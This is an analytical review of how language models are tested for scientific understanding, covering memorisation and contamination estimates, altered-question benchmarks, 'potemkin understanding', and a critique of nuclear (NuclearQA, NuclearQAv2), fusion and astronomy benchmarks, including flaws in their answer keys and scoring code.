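| Published items, four options | 76% | 76% |
| New items, four options | 40% | 70% |
| New items, free response | 20% | 60% |

A tester can estimate m by using both a published set and a new set of equal difficulty and the same format. If a model scores s on the published set and f on the new one, the formula gives 1 − s = (1 − m)(1 − f), so m = 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − f). For the first model, m is 1 − 0.24/0.60, or 0.6.

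The estimate stops working for very strong models. A model that can work out the answers to 95% of new questions would score at most five percentage points lower on them than on the published questions, even if it had memorised every published answer. A small drop therefore shows that the model did not need its memory for that kind of question, but not how much it had memorised.

The formula treats memory as all or nothing, although a model may remember half a solution. It attributes every correct answer on a memorised item to memory, although the model might also be able to work some of them out. It assumes that memorised items are as hard as the rest, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates more often for the easier CodeForces problems. Its most serious simplification is to assume that memorising one item does not help the model answer others. When Spiesberger and colleagues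 trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. With duplicates as rare as they are in real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, though the one used as a comparison for MuSR was so hard for Olmo 3 that it scored close to chance. The model had apparently learned a skill specific to MuSR problems, which went beyond recalling particular answers but was much narrower than general reasoning.

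### New questions and altered numbers

The most direct way to test for memorisation is to write new questions that match the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The new set, GSM1k, has about 1,200 problems of similar difficulty, which people wrote without help from language models. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

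Changing the numbers in existing problems takes less work, because a program can do it. In *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 physics problems from sources such as textbooks and exam papers, then made three versions of each with different numbers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.5 points across 15 models, and from 79% to 51% for OpenAI's o3. The researchers attribute the fall to memorisation.

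The scoring rule, rather than memorisation, could explain much of the drop. A model earned credit for an altered problem only if it solved every version. If o3 had a 79% chance of solving each version, independently of the others, it would solve all three 49% of the time (0.79³) without having memorised anything. In practice, a model that solves one version is more likely to solve the next, so its expected score without memorisation is between 49% and 79%. The observed 51% is therefore compatible with a great deal of memorisation or with none. Reporting the average accuracy on individual versions would have distinguished these cases.

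*VAR-MATH* (2025) altered the values in contest mathematics problems. Under the stricter of its two scoring rules, leading models such as DeepSeek-R1 lost less than 5% of their score on the easier contest but up to 28.1% on the harder AIME. The new values may have caused some of that loss by making the problems harder, since contest organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes more generally that new numbers also change a problem's mathematical constraints.

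Rewording questions avoids this difficulty because the mathematics stays the same. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), accuracy on reworded competition problems fell by 3 to 6 points for each of 12 models, with GPT-4.1 dropping from 94.0% to 89.7%. Strong and weak models lost similar amounts, which could be due to memorised wording or to a few unclear paraphrases that would mislead every model. In any altered test, an error in a new question or its answer looks just like a failure by the model, as with the faulty physics items that Ansari and colleagues found.

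The kind of mistake a model makes is often better evidence of memorisation than the size of the drop in its score. If one number in a problem changes, a model that relies on memory may still give the old answer, while a model that reasons badly will usually give some other wrong answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 leading models on 25 famous logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the altered versions, where they often repeated the solution to the original puzzle.

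Results in school science suggest that models can do more than recall. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) includes separate recall, conceptual and applied questions on each topic. In one high-school biology topic, the scores were 0.96, 0.92 and 0.94 respectively. This is evidence against a large gap between recall and application in well-covered material. It is weaker evidence about specialised fields, because applied questions about school biology may still resemble published exercises.

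### Changed laws of physics

Testers can also change the science itself. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave models plain descriptions of events in invented worlds. In one of these, force is proportional to velocity rather than to acceleration, so a block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops when the pull ends. The test had several stages:

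1. The model infers rules from 12 observations, without using words such as "mass" or "friction".
2. It restates the rules so that someone else could apply them.
3. It predicts what will happen in new situations, with numbers.
4. It reviews its own work for errors.

Each stage ran in a new session, and the model saw only its earlier written answers. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts per world. Together they passed 6 of 15 attempts in this world, 6 of 15 in a world that follows Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a world where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second.

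These pass rates understate what the models got right. In the force-and-velocity world, GPT-5.5 inferred correct rules and made correct predictions in all five attempts, but failed three because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. Without that criterion, the three models would have passed 9 of 15 attempts. None of their 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction with the ratio from ordinary physics. Gemini, however, usually reintroduced Newton's law when it inferred the rules. In the shrinking world, models almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated its size from ordinary physics.

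Familiar physics therefore interferes only in some cases. Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) let models run their own experiments in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. The best of 11 models succeeded in about half the worlds and consistently failed where something was hidden, such as an unseen type of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and the definition of domain understanding requires both.

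### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Even without contamination, a model could know a definition but be unable to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues study this gap in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that exams for people need only a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. They call a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. A model that misunderstands the concept in other ways could still pass, which they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

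They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly:

| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
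| Generate | Write a game in which one player has a dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku so that it follows the rules | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the share of wrong answers because the researchers scaled it so that 1 means no better than chance. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this scaling makes the rate look larger. The post also halves the other two rates, which the researchers had not doubled. Its more important objection is that students can also memorise definitions, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. The researchers gave examples of mistakes that people who understand a concept would not make, but did not measure how often people fail the same tasks. Without that comparison, the rates show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use the concept,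 but not that models differ from people in this respect.

Some tasks also required more than knowing the concept. One game-theory task called for a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated and a set number of outcomes in which neither player could gain without the other losing. Someone who knows what such an outcome is could still make a mistake when building the table. Gemini 2.0 failed every game-theory generation task but only 18% of those in psychology, which suggests that the constraints account for part of the failures.

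Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce examples of a concept and later judge whether those examples fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, did so in less than 2%. Greater consistency does not guarantee correctness. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar checks on ten models, most of them newer, using 491 concepts. In medical cases, the more consistent models also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had identified.

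None of the 32 original concepts comes from natural science. The nearest evidence from a technical field comes from *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), which found that models noticed when a term appeared in the wrong context but did not reliably judge whether its definition was correct. A similar study of groundwater would ask a model to state Darcy's law, sort new sites by whether the law holds, and then alter a site so that the law no longer holds there.

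### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks give credit for a single correct answer, which a model might not repeat if the question were reworded slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

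The strictest measure is the probability that 16 answers from a model, four to each question in a family, are all correct. If the model answers question j correctly cⱼ times out of six, the probability that four of those six answers, chosen at random, are all correct is C(cⱼ, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The family score is the product of the four questions' probabilities. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. Its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but its family score is 5/15, or 33%.

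The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the family measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the family measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 and 29.4 points, respectively.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a gap of this kind is partly arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, its 97.8% accuracy would have given it 16 right answers in a row only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

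The scores do not estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the makers kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had got wrong. There is also no human score for consistency, because people answered each original question only once. They worked without tools and were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores.

For a narrow science, the method is more useful than the scores. An engineer who asks about the same reactor twice in different words needs the same correct answer both times, and a test made of question families can check for that. Most failures in *Humanity's First Exam* had little to do with memorisation, since the questions were new and 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. On the mathematical and rule-following families, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the strict measure. But in 8% of wrong answers, models either solved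 the familiar version of a question whose details had changed or accepted a false premise, so the errors found with altered puzzles in 2025 had become rarer but still occurred.

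## Two benchmarks for nuclear science

An obvious way to address the shortage of nuclear questions in general benchmarks is to write a benchmark only about nuclear science, and two US national laboratories have done so. Pacific Northwest published NuclearQA in 2023, and Los Alamos published a much larger set, NuclearQAv2, in 2026. Both are good cases for checking whether covering the right subject is enough to make a benchmark a test of understanding.

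### How specialists wrote and marked NuclearQA

Acharya and colleagues had specialists write all 100 questions by hand after rejecting two cheaper methods. Questions that programs extracted from text were poor, and it seemed wrong to test models on questions that similar models could produce. Crowdworkers are the usual alternative, but the general public doesn't know nuclear science.

The set has 31 easy, 33 medium and 36 hard questions, as judged from a nuclear specialist's point of view. Seventeen answers are numbers, 26 are scientific terms such as an element's symbol, 20 combine the two, and 37 are of other kinds. Thirty questions require an answer with several correct parts, such as the three main particles in an atom. Seventy-five questions are short, and 25 are open questions that call for a longer answer.

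A specialist read every response and gave it a mark from 5 (correct) to 1 (nonsense or outside the subject). The numbers of responses at each mark were:

| Model | Parameters | 5: correct | 4: partly correct | 3: wrong but related | 2: unrelated but nuclear | 1: nonsense | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 27 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 32 | 2.90 |
| Galactica | 1.3 billion | 16 | 13 | 29 | 23 | 19 | 2.84 |
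| Flan-T5 | 0.77 billion | 13 | 13 | 50 | 18 | 6 | 3.09 |
| UnifiedQA | 0.77 billion | 5 | 4 | 11 | 48 | 32 | 2.02 |

Flan-T5 has the highest average because half of its answers were wrong but on topic, and each of those earned 3 marks out of 5. Acharya and colleagues saw the problem and sensibly ranked the models by fully correct answers instead, as in an Olympic medal table. An engineer would spot nonsense at once but might believe a wrong answer that was on topic, so an answer with a higher mark is not necessarily more useful.

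Some of the nonsense came from models that kept generating text when they should have stopped. Llama 2 often invented further questions and answered them, or made up multiple-choice options and picked one. One model, asked how photons interact with matter, produced an imaginary online discussion of the question. Such failures reflect how a model responds to a prompt as much as its nuclear knowledge.

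The four models tested were small even for 2023, and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released seven months before the paper, was not among them. The results show that these models knew little nuclear science, but they are not evidence of what current models know.

### NuclearQA against its own argument

Acharya and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for relying on trivia and exam material. Yet three-quarters of their own questions are short ones that they describe as "trivia-style". Examples include questions about the number of neutrons in a uranium-238 atom, the chemical symbol for tungsten, the weakest fundamental force and the mass of an electron. A model can answer all of these from memory, and several are general knowledge.

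Acharya and colleagues base their defence on a comparison with NQuAD, the nuclear reading set in which every answer is in a supplied paragraph. NuclearQA supplies no paragraph, so a model has to use its own knowledge. That is a real improvement, but the model still only has to remember a fact instead of finding one. Acharya and colleagues go further and conclude that the set is an appropriate measure of a model's understanding of the nuclear domain, but the short questions do not support that conclusion.

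Some other questions test understanding better. Fourteen of the 100 begin with "Why", the form that Barman and colleagues recommend for testing explanation. One is why some reactors contain poison rods, which absorb neutrons. A separate item is a simple what-if question about what would happen to the reaction if someone removed the rods. But any introduction to reactors contains both answers, so a model may have stored them too. A few items require calculation, such as finding the average distance a neutron travels through iron before it interacts.

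As with other recall tests, a low score on NuclearQA is more informative than a high one. Llama 2's 27 correct answers were good evidence of a gap, but a score of 95 would be much weaker evidence that the gap had closed.

The answer key also contains mistakes, even though experts wrote the benchmark. One question is how much of a material with a half-life of 100 years remains after 400 years. Four half-lives leave 1/16, but the key gives 1/8. Another question is about cross sections, which measure how likely a neutron is to interact with a nucleus. The total is 19 barns, of which elastic scattering accounts for 10 and inelastic scattering for 2. That leaves 7 for absorption, but the key gives 5.

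The errors in explanations are worse, because those items come closest to testing understanding. According to the key, heavy-water reactors can use less enriched uranium because heavy water holds more heat. The actual reason is that heavy water absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water, leaving more to cause fission. Another question asks why water-moderated reactors need highly enriched uranium. A model that understood the field would reject this question, because ordinary power reactors of this kind run on uranium enriched to roughly 3% to 5%, and the key to a different item puts the threshold for "highly enriched" at 20%.

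Automatic scoring can't correct for a bad answer key, as a specialist marking by hand can. Acharya and colleagues rejected F1, which measures word overlap, for scoring NuclearQA, but Yeom and Yu (2026) used it in *KAERI-GPT*. They tested a model that the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had trained on public nuclear texts and about 4,000 internal technical reports. It scored 34.5%, compared with 29.8% for the model it was built from and 31.3% for GPT-4.

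Those figures are hard to interpret because F1 penalizes extra words even when the answer is correct. If the key is "146" and a model writes "A uranium-238 atom has 146 neutrons", one of its six words matches, so it scores 2 × 1/(6 + 1), or 29%. A model could gain several points by learning to write shorter answers. The Korean model also did better on a licensing exam and on longer descriptive questions, so the extra training may well have helped, but the NuclearQA figures add little to that evidence.

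### Twelve times as many questions

*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix the first benchmark's small size and dependence on human markers. It has 1,239 questions of three kinds. The 750 true-or-false or yes-or-no questions are meant to test factual knowledge, the 206 with numerical answers are meant to test quantitative reasoning, and the 283 "verbal" questions, which take a word or a short phrase, are meant to test conceptual understanding.

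All the items are taken from or based on one textbook, *Introduction to Nuclear Engineering*, which Yuchi and colleagues cite in a 1977 edition. Specialists supplied some of the true-or-false questions, and the numerical questions are the textbook's own exercises. The team used Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, to generate the remaining questions and answers from passages of the book, and people then removed incomplete or ambiguous ones. The team left out the book's figures.

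A single book is a narrow sample of a field, and there is a high risk that textbook exercises were in a model's training data. Increasing the number of items from 100 to 1,239 makes the average score more precise but no more representative of the field.

The sample items are less demanding than their labels suggest. The example of conceptual understanding asks for the term for nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons, which is "isotopes". This is a vocabulary question, and NuclearQA has almost the same one among its short items. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models could define a concept correctly and still misapply it, and naming a concept from its definition is easier than defining it.

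The numerical example is more interesting. It asks how much natural uranium an enrichment plant needs to produce fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235. The expected answer is 200 kg. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, so if none were lost the answer would be about 141 kg. But a plant always leaves some in its waste. For a share x_f in the natural uranium, x_p in the fuel and x_w in the waste, the amount needed per kilogram of uranium-235 in the fuel is

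F = (1 − x_w/x_p) / (x_f − x_w)

The question does not state the uranium-235 content of the waste, and the answer depends on it. With fuel enriched to 3%, F is 158 kg if the waste contains 0.1% uranium-235, 183 kg if it contains 0.2%, and 219 kg if it contains 0.3%. Yuchi and colleagues accept any answer within 15% of the reference, so 183 kg and 219 kg count as correct, but 158 kg counts as wrong even though the calculation is sound.

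A specialist would want to see which share the model assumed and why. The instructions forbid this, telling the model to give only the number, without reasoning. A marker therefore cannot tell a model that chose a sensible value from one that remembered 200. (Some models can reason before they reply, but the score would not reveal it.)

### What the nine scores support

Yuchi and colleagues tested nine models three times each. The third column below applies the usual correction for guessing between two options, and everything else is as they report it, in percent:

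| Model | True or false | True or false, corrected | Numeric | Verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 60.4 | 66.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9 | 59.8 | 72.3 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6 | 59.2 | 79.1 | 78.3 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 79.2 | 58.5 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0 | 52.0 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 46.1 | 67.0 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7 | 43.5 | 47.1 | 48.7 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 57.0 | 14.0 | 58.4 | 70.8 |
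| Mistral 7B | 38.3 | −23.4 | 3.1 | 51.6 |

They write that most models do best on the true-or-false questions, which they take as a sign that recognising facts is easier than calculating or explaining. But in their own figures, six of the nine models score highest on the verbal questions, although Nemotron's margin is negligible.

Yuchi and colleagues also find that numerical questions are the hardest for many models. But random guessing would score about 50% on true-or-false questions and close to nothing on numerical ones. Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-5.2's true-or-false score from 80% to about 60%, below its 67% on numerical questions. All nine models then score lower on true-or-false questions than on numerical ones, whereas only Amazon Nova Pro did so before. This removes the main support for their conclusion that quantitative reasoning lags behind factual knowledge. It does not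 prove that the calculations were easier, because the correction assumes blind guessing and equal numbers of true and false answers, and the paper does not report the balance.

Mistral 7B's results probably have little to do with nuclear science. The model scored 38% on 750 true-or-false questions, where random answers would nearly always score between 46% and 54%. This suggests that the scoring program could not read many of its replies. The scoring code printed with the paper fits this explanation. The code accepts a true-or-false answer only if it appears alone or in a marked box, so a correct answer in an ordinary sentence fails. For a numerical question it accepts only a bare number, so "200 kg" would fail too. Yuchi and colleagues instead attribute the model's 3% score on numerical questions to difficulty with multi-step reasoning.

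The printed code has another fault, which could affect any model. It cuts off a numerical reply at the first full stop, even when that is a decimal point, so 0.35 becomes 0. If the tests used this code, the numerical scores are too low by an unknown amount.

For verbal answers, the code specifies GPT-J-6B, a small model from 2021, as the judge. The judge receives the tested model's answer and the reference answer but not the question, and its instructions require a correct answer to share some wording with the reference. A correct synonym could therefore be marked wrong. Yuchi and colleagues leave a comparison with human markers to future work, so the judge's accuracy is unknown.

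The four best models all score within a point of 80% on the true-or-false questions, although they differ by more than 12 points on calculations. One possible reason is that a sizeable share of the true-or-false questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, as in parts of MMLU. Comparing the models' mistakes would help to test this explanation.

Llama 3 70B may also have had an advantage because it generated some of the true-or-false questions. It beat GPT-4o by about three points on that set but trailed it by ten on calculations and seven on verbal questions. Even the much smaller Llama 3 8B came within two points of GPT-4o on the true-or-false set. This could happen if the Llama models share mistakes that Llama 3 70B introduced into the questions, but it could also happen if the key has more true answers than false ones and the Llama models tend to answer "true".

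The combined score is of limited use for choosing a model. True-or-false questions make up 60% of it, and the top four models score between 78.4% and 79.2%. The margins of error that Yuchi and colleagues give describe variation between repeated runs. The uncertainty from having only 1,239 questions is larger, at about 1.2 percentage points, so the order of the top four is not settled. The combined score also obscures the 13-point gap between gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5.2 on calculations, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

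### Specialised questions that reward looking up

Other nuclear question sets have the same weakness as these two. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Nuclear Domain-Specific Data* (Anwar, de Costa and colleagues, 2024) uses questions from a textbook on CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. One question is how long a plant can go without Class III power, a category of backup supply. ChatGPT-3.5 answered 72 hours and fluently described the maintenance this would allow. The correct answer is five minutes. ChatGPT answered correctly when a search program gave it relevant passages from the book.

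Few questions are more specialised than this one, and the first answer would be dangerous in a control room. But the model needed only the right sentence to correct it, not a better understanding of reactors. A test of understanding would ask why the limit is minutes rather than days, or what fails first once it has passed. Facts about a narrow subject are rarer and so harder to recall, but a model that has them needs no more understanding to answer than it would in a broader subject, so a narrow subject does not by itself make a benchmark a test of understanding.

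*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) uses a more demanding test, made up of 14 professional exams that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set for future reactor operators between 2015 and 2021. The exams have 697 usable four-option questions on reactor theory, components and thermodynamics, and the pass mark is 80%. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 52% and passed none of the exams. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 questions from the Commission's public question banks, with step-by-step explanations written by a stronger model, and let it search government handbooks. It then scored 79.8% and passed eight exams.

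The rise could reflect learning about reactors, practice with one style of question, or both. Hwang and colleagues deleted every training question whose text matched an exam question, so the model was not repeating memorised questions word for word, but they acknowledge that reworded versions remained. The Commission draws 40 of the 50 questions on each exam directly from its question banks and derives another five from bank questions, so closely related questions are common.

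Results on questions with figures suggest that the gain was narrow. Without the handbooks, training raised the score on text-only questions from 47% to 78% but lowered it on questions with figures from 71% to 65%. Better knowledge of reactors should have improved both scores. The comparison is imperfect because the training left the image-reading part of the model unchanged and the two groups contain different questions.

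The Commission required human candidates for a licence to pass an operating test and a written exam about a particular plant, as well as this exam. Hwang and colleagues accordingly limit their claims to generic knowledge, and they do not say that their model passes this exam.

### Why the makers prefer short questions

Despite these criticisms, short items have practical advantages. The first is that they save expert time. Acharya and colleagues call the demand for expert time their main limitation, though a specialist had to read only 400 responses, from four models answering 100 questions each. Nine models answering the 1,239 questions of NuclearQAv2 three times produce 33,453 responses. Marking them by hand, at two minutes each, would take more than 1,100 hours.

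Short answers also make marking more consistent and allow a program to do it. For this reason, Yuchi and colleagues required their benchmark's answers to be concise and unambiguous. Short answers also allow wider coverage, because a team can check dozens of facts about fuel, shielding, detectors and decay in the time a specialist needs to write and mark one question about a reactor fault.

These are good reasons to use short questions as a first screen, but not to describe the result as conceptual understanding, as their makers do. One of the better true-or-false items in NuclearQAv2 is the claim that alpha and beta decay both give continuous energy spectra. It is false because alpha particles from a given decay come out at a few fixed energies, while beta particles share the decay energy with a neutrino in varying proportions. Asking what the beta spectrum would look like without the neutrino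 would test the same physics and also require the reason, but it would need a marker who could judge the answer.

Some nuclear users mainly want a good search tool, and a look-up test is the right one for them. Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Atomic Canyon, a company that makes AI tools for nuclear plants, and Idaho National Laboratory planned an open set of benchmarks for systems that answer from public nuclear documents. A high score on these benchmarks would be fair evidence that a system can find the documents plant staff need.

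## Open-ended expert tests in fusion and astronomy

Most answers in the two nuclear benchmarks are short because written explanations take so long to mark. In 2026, a team led by Los Alamos asked for fuller answers in a fusion test, and a team led by Oak Ridge, another US national laboratory, did the same in astronomy. Both teams had language models do most of the marking.

### Questions on inertial fusion

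In inertial confinement fusion, a driver such as a powerful laser crushes a small capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The collapsing shell heats a spot at the centre until nuclei fuse and release fast helium nuclei, known as alpha particles. If these particles leave enough of their energy in the compressed fuel, the heating sustains itself and the fuel ignites.

Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, tested 22 models on 250 questions from fusion scientists. Two researchers vetted each question and its reference answer. Of the questions, 73 test qualitative reasoning, 64 require a numerical calculation, 60 require a symbolic derivation and 52 ask for the relevant equation. Only one is multiple choice, because the team wanted models to produce answers instead of selecting them. Each model answered every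 question three times without internet access, for a total of 16,500 answers.

Some of the questions need little knowledge of fusion. One asks how much stronger the electrical force between two protons is than the gravitational force when they are ten microns apart. Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so the ratio is about 10³⁶ at any distance. Other questions ask for a list of instabilities or a standard equation, which a model could recall from memory even though the format is free-response.

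The marking scheme gives credit for more than the final result. For a numerical answer, the value earns 55% of the marks, units and dimensions 15%, method 20%, and assumptions and uncertainty 10%. For a conceptual answer, 60% depends on making the required claims, 25% on factual correctness, 10% on the causal explanation and 5% on relevance. Two caps override these weights:

- An answer with a critical physics error, such as a wrong equation or wrong units, gets at most 40%, even if its final number is right.
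- A correct value from an invalid or contradictory derivation gets at most 70%.

If two mistakes in a calculation cancel out, exact match gives full marks, whereas this scheme gives 70% at most.

Three model judges (GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Nemotron Ultra) grade each answer without knowing which model wrote it. The answer's score is the median of their scores, and a critical error counts if at least two judges find it.

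### What the average hides

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score, 69.2 out of 100. The table shows results by question type for the four best models, Prospero (which the team trained on fusion literature), and the general model Prospero was built from. The totals in the last two rows are approximate.

| Model | Qualitative | Numerical | Symbolic | Equation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.2 | 58.9 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 69.2 |
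| Inkling Small | 64.4 | 53.7 | 74.6 | 72.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | 55.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 63.2 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 59.2 | 48.5 | 61.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| Prospero | 51.7 | 23.2 | 39.5 | 46.1 | 40 |
| Prospero's base model | 32.3 | 18.8 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 30 |

Numerical questions were the hardest for every model. The judges found critical errors in 58% to 71% of numerical answers, depending on the model. Even at the lowest of those rates, only 42% of a model's numerical answers are free of critical errors, but its score could still reach 0.58 × 40 + 0.42 × 100, or about 65. Claude Sonnet 5's 58.9 is therefore not the share of calculations it got right. Someone who plans to use the answers needs to know how many are free of critical errors. Critical errors are defined broadly, however, and include slips in units as well as misunderstandings of the physics.

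Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, scored 70.1 on symbolic derivation and 34.1 on qualitative reasoning. Its average over the two is about 52, which a model that is mediocre at both could also score. A physicist might reasonably use Muse Glimmer to check algebra but not to explain an unexpected measurement.

Scores also varied by topic. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88.9 on plasma equations and 83.4 on transport properties, such as how well a plasma conducts heat, but 58.3 on hydrodynamics and 55.0 on concepts of inertial fusion, such as the different ways to ignite a capsule. The first two topics have only 14 and 11 questions, so their scores are rough. The pattern is consistent with models doing best on material that general plasma textbooks cover.

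### Missing facts and faulty reasoning

Radha and colleagues let two models search the literature before answering the same questions, to find out how many errors came from gaps in knowledge. The score of the smaller model, Gemma 4, rose from 34.7 to 48.5 with one search system and 49.4 with another, because it made fewer critical errors. GPT-5.4's score rose from 63.2 to 63.9 and 64.5, but neither change was statistically significant.

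Gemma 4 apparently lacked facts and formulas that documents could supply. GPT-5.4 lost about 37 points without documents and recovered about one with them, so most of its errors probably came from choosing the wrong equation or misapplying the right one. Alternatively, the searches may have missed the relevant papers, or the information may not be in the published literature, which under-reports failed experiments in this field.

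### A ripple that outgrows its equation

One of the study's two longer problems, or "stress tests", tests whether a model knows when a formula applies, as well as the formula itself. It concerns the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, in which any ripple on the boundary between two fluids grows when the lighter fluid pushes against the heavier one. This instability can spoil the compression of a fusion capsule. The problem gives an acceleration g of 8.2 × 10¹⁵ cm/s² and an Atwood number A of 0.5, so the heavy fluid is three times as dense as the light one. The ripple has an initial amplitude η₀ of 1 micron and a wavelength λ of 100 microns. The model has to find the ripple's amplitude after 1 and 3.3 nanoseconds.

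While the ripple is small, and if the boundary starts at rest, its amplitude is

η(t) = η₀ cosh(γt), where γ = √(Agk) and k = 2π/λ

Here γ is about 1.6 per nanosecond, so the amplitude after 1 nanosecond is 2.6 microns. At 3.3 nanoseconds the same formula gives 100 microns, as large as the wavelength. This second result can't be right, because the formula holds only for ripples much smaller than their wavelength.

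A solver therefore needs a second model for the later stage. One approach is to use the formula until the amplitude reaches 10 microns, a tenth of the wavelength, and then assume that the ripple keeps growing at the speed it has reached. The switch comes at 1.86 nanoseconds, when the speed is about 16 microns per nanosecond. By 3.3 nanoseconds the amplitude is 10 + 16 × 1.44, or about 33 microns. Switching instead when the speed matches the known final speed of a rising bubble gives about 34 microns.

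None of the four best models calculated the later amplitude correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling Small warned that the growth would no longer follow the simple formula, but did not work out what would replace it. Nemotron Ultra used the simple formula for both times and GPT-5.4 used a purely exponential one, so neither accounted for the change in growth. They used a formula where it does not hold, which is the same kind of mistake as applying Darcy's law to a flooded cave. For one attempt at the problem, Mistral mistakenly awarded 100, but the other two judges saw a critical error and gave 40, so the median score was 40.

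The question is flawed too, because it does not say that the boundary starts at rest. A model that assumes purely exponential growth gets 5.0 microns at 1 nanosecond instead of 2.6, and Radha and colleagues would also accept that answer if the model justified it. But exponential growth gives 200 microns for the later figure, which is even less plausible.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, discussed the formula's limits better when it had retrieved documents, but still did not find the answer. It answered correctly after the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that growth changes from a hyperbolic cosine to a steady speed, and asked for a simple model of the change. The new wording gave away the step that the problem was meant to test. GPT-5.6 Sol could do the mathematics, but it had not recognised on its own that the formula reaches a limit and a second model is needed.

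This is a single problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the other stress test. The model had to work out the conditions under which a plasma of protons and boron could sustain fusion, using three supplied references and a program it wrote and ran. It derived a condition for ignition and calculated reaction rates within 2.44% of values it read from a published graph. It also pointed out that one of its references omits relativistic effects, which matter for electrons at these temperatures. Fusion scientists checked the results in detail and judged them consistent with the assumptions the model had been given.

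### Astronomy problems from an olympiad

The Oak Ridge test takes its questions from the exam papers of a US astronomy olympiad for school students. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) collected 300 free-response questions from 2017 to 2026, 204 of which need no picture. In one question, the solver must find the size of an "atom" made of a neutron and an electron held together only by gravity. This requires adapting Niels Bohr's reasoning about the hydrogen atom by replacing the electrical force with gravity. The radius is about 10²⁹ metres, far larger than the observable universe.

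GPT-5 marked each answer against the official solution as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). On the text-only questions, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.68 and GPT-OSS 120B 0.65. These scores may understate what the models can do, because GPT-5.5 ran without additional reasoning and GPT-OSS 120B used a low-reasoning setting.

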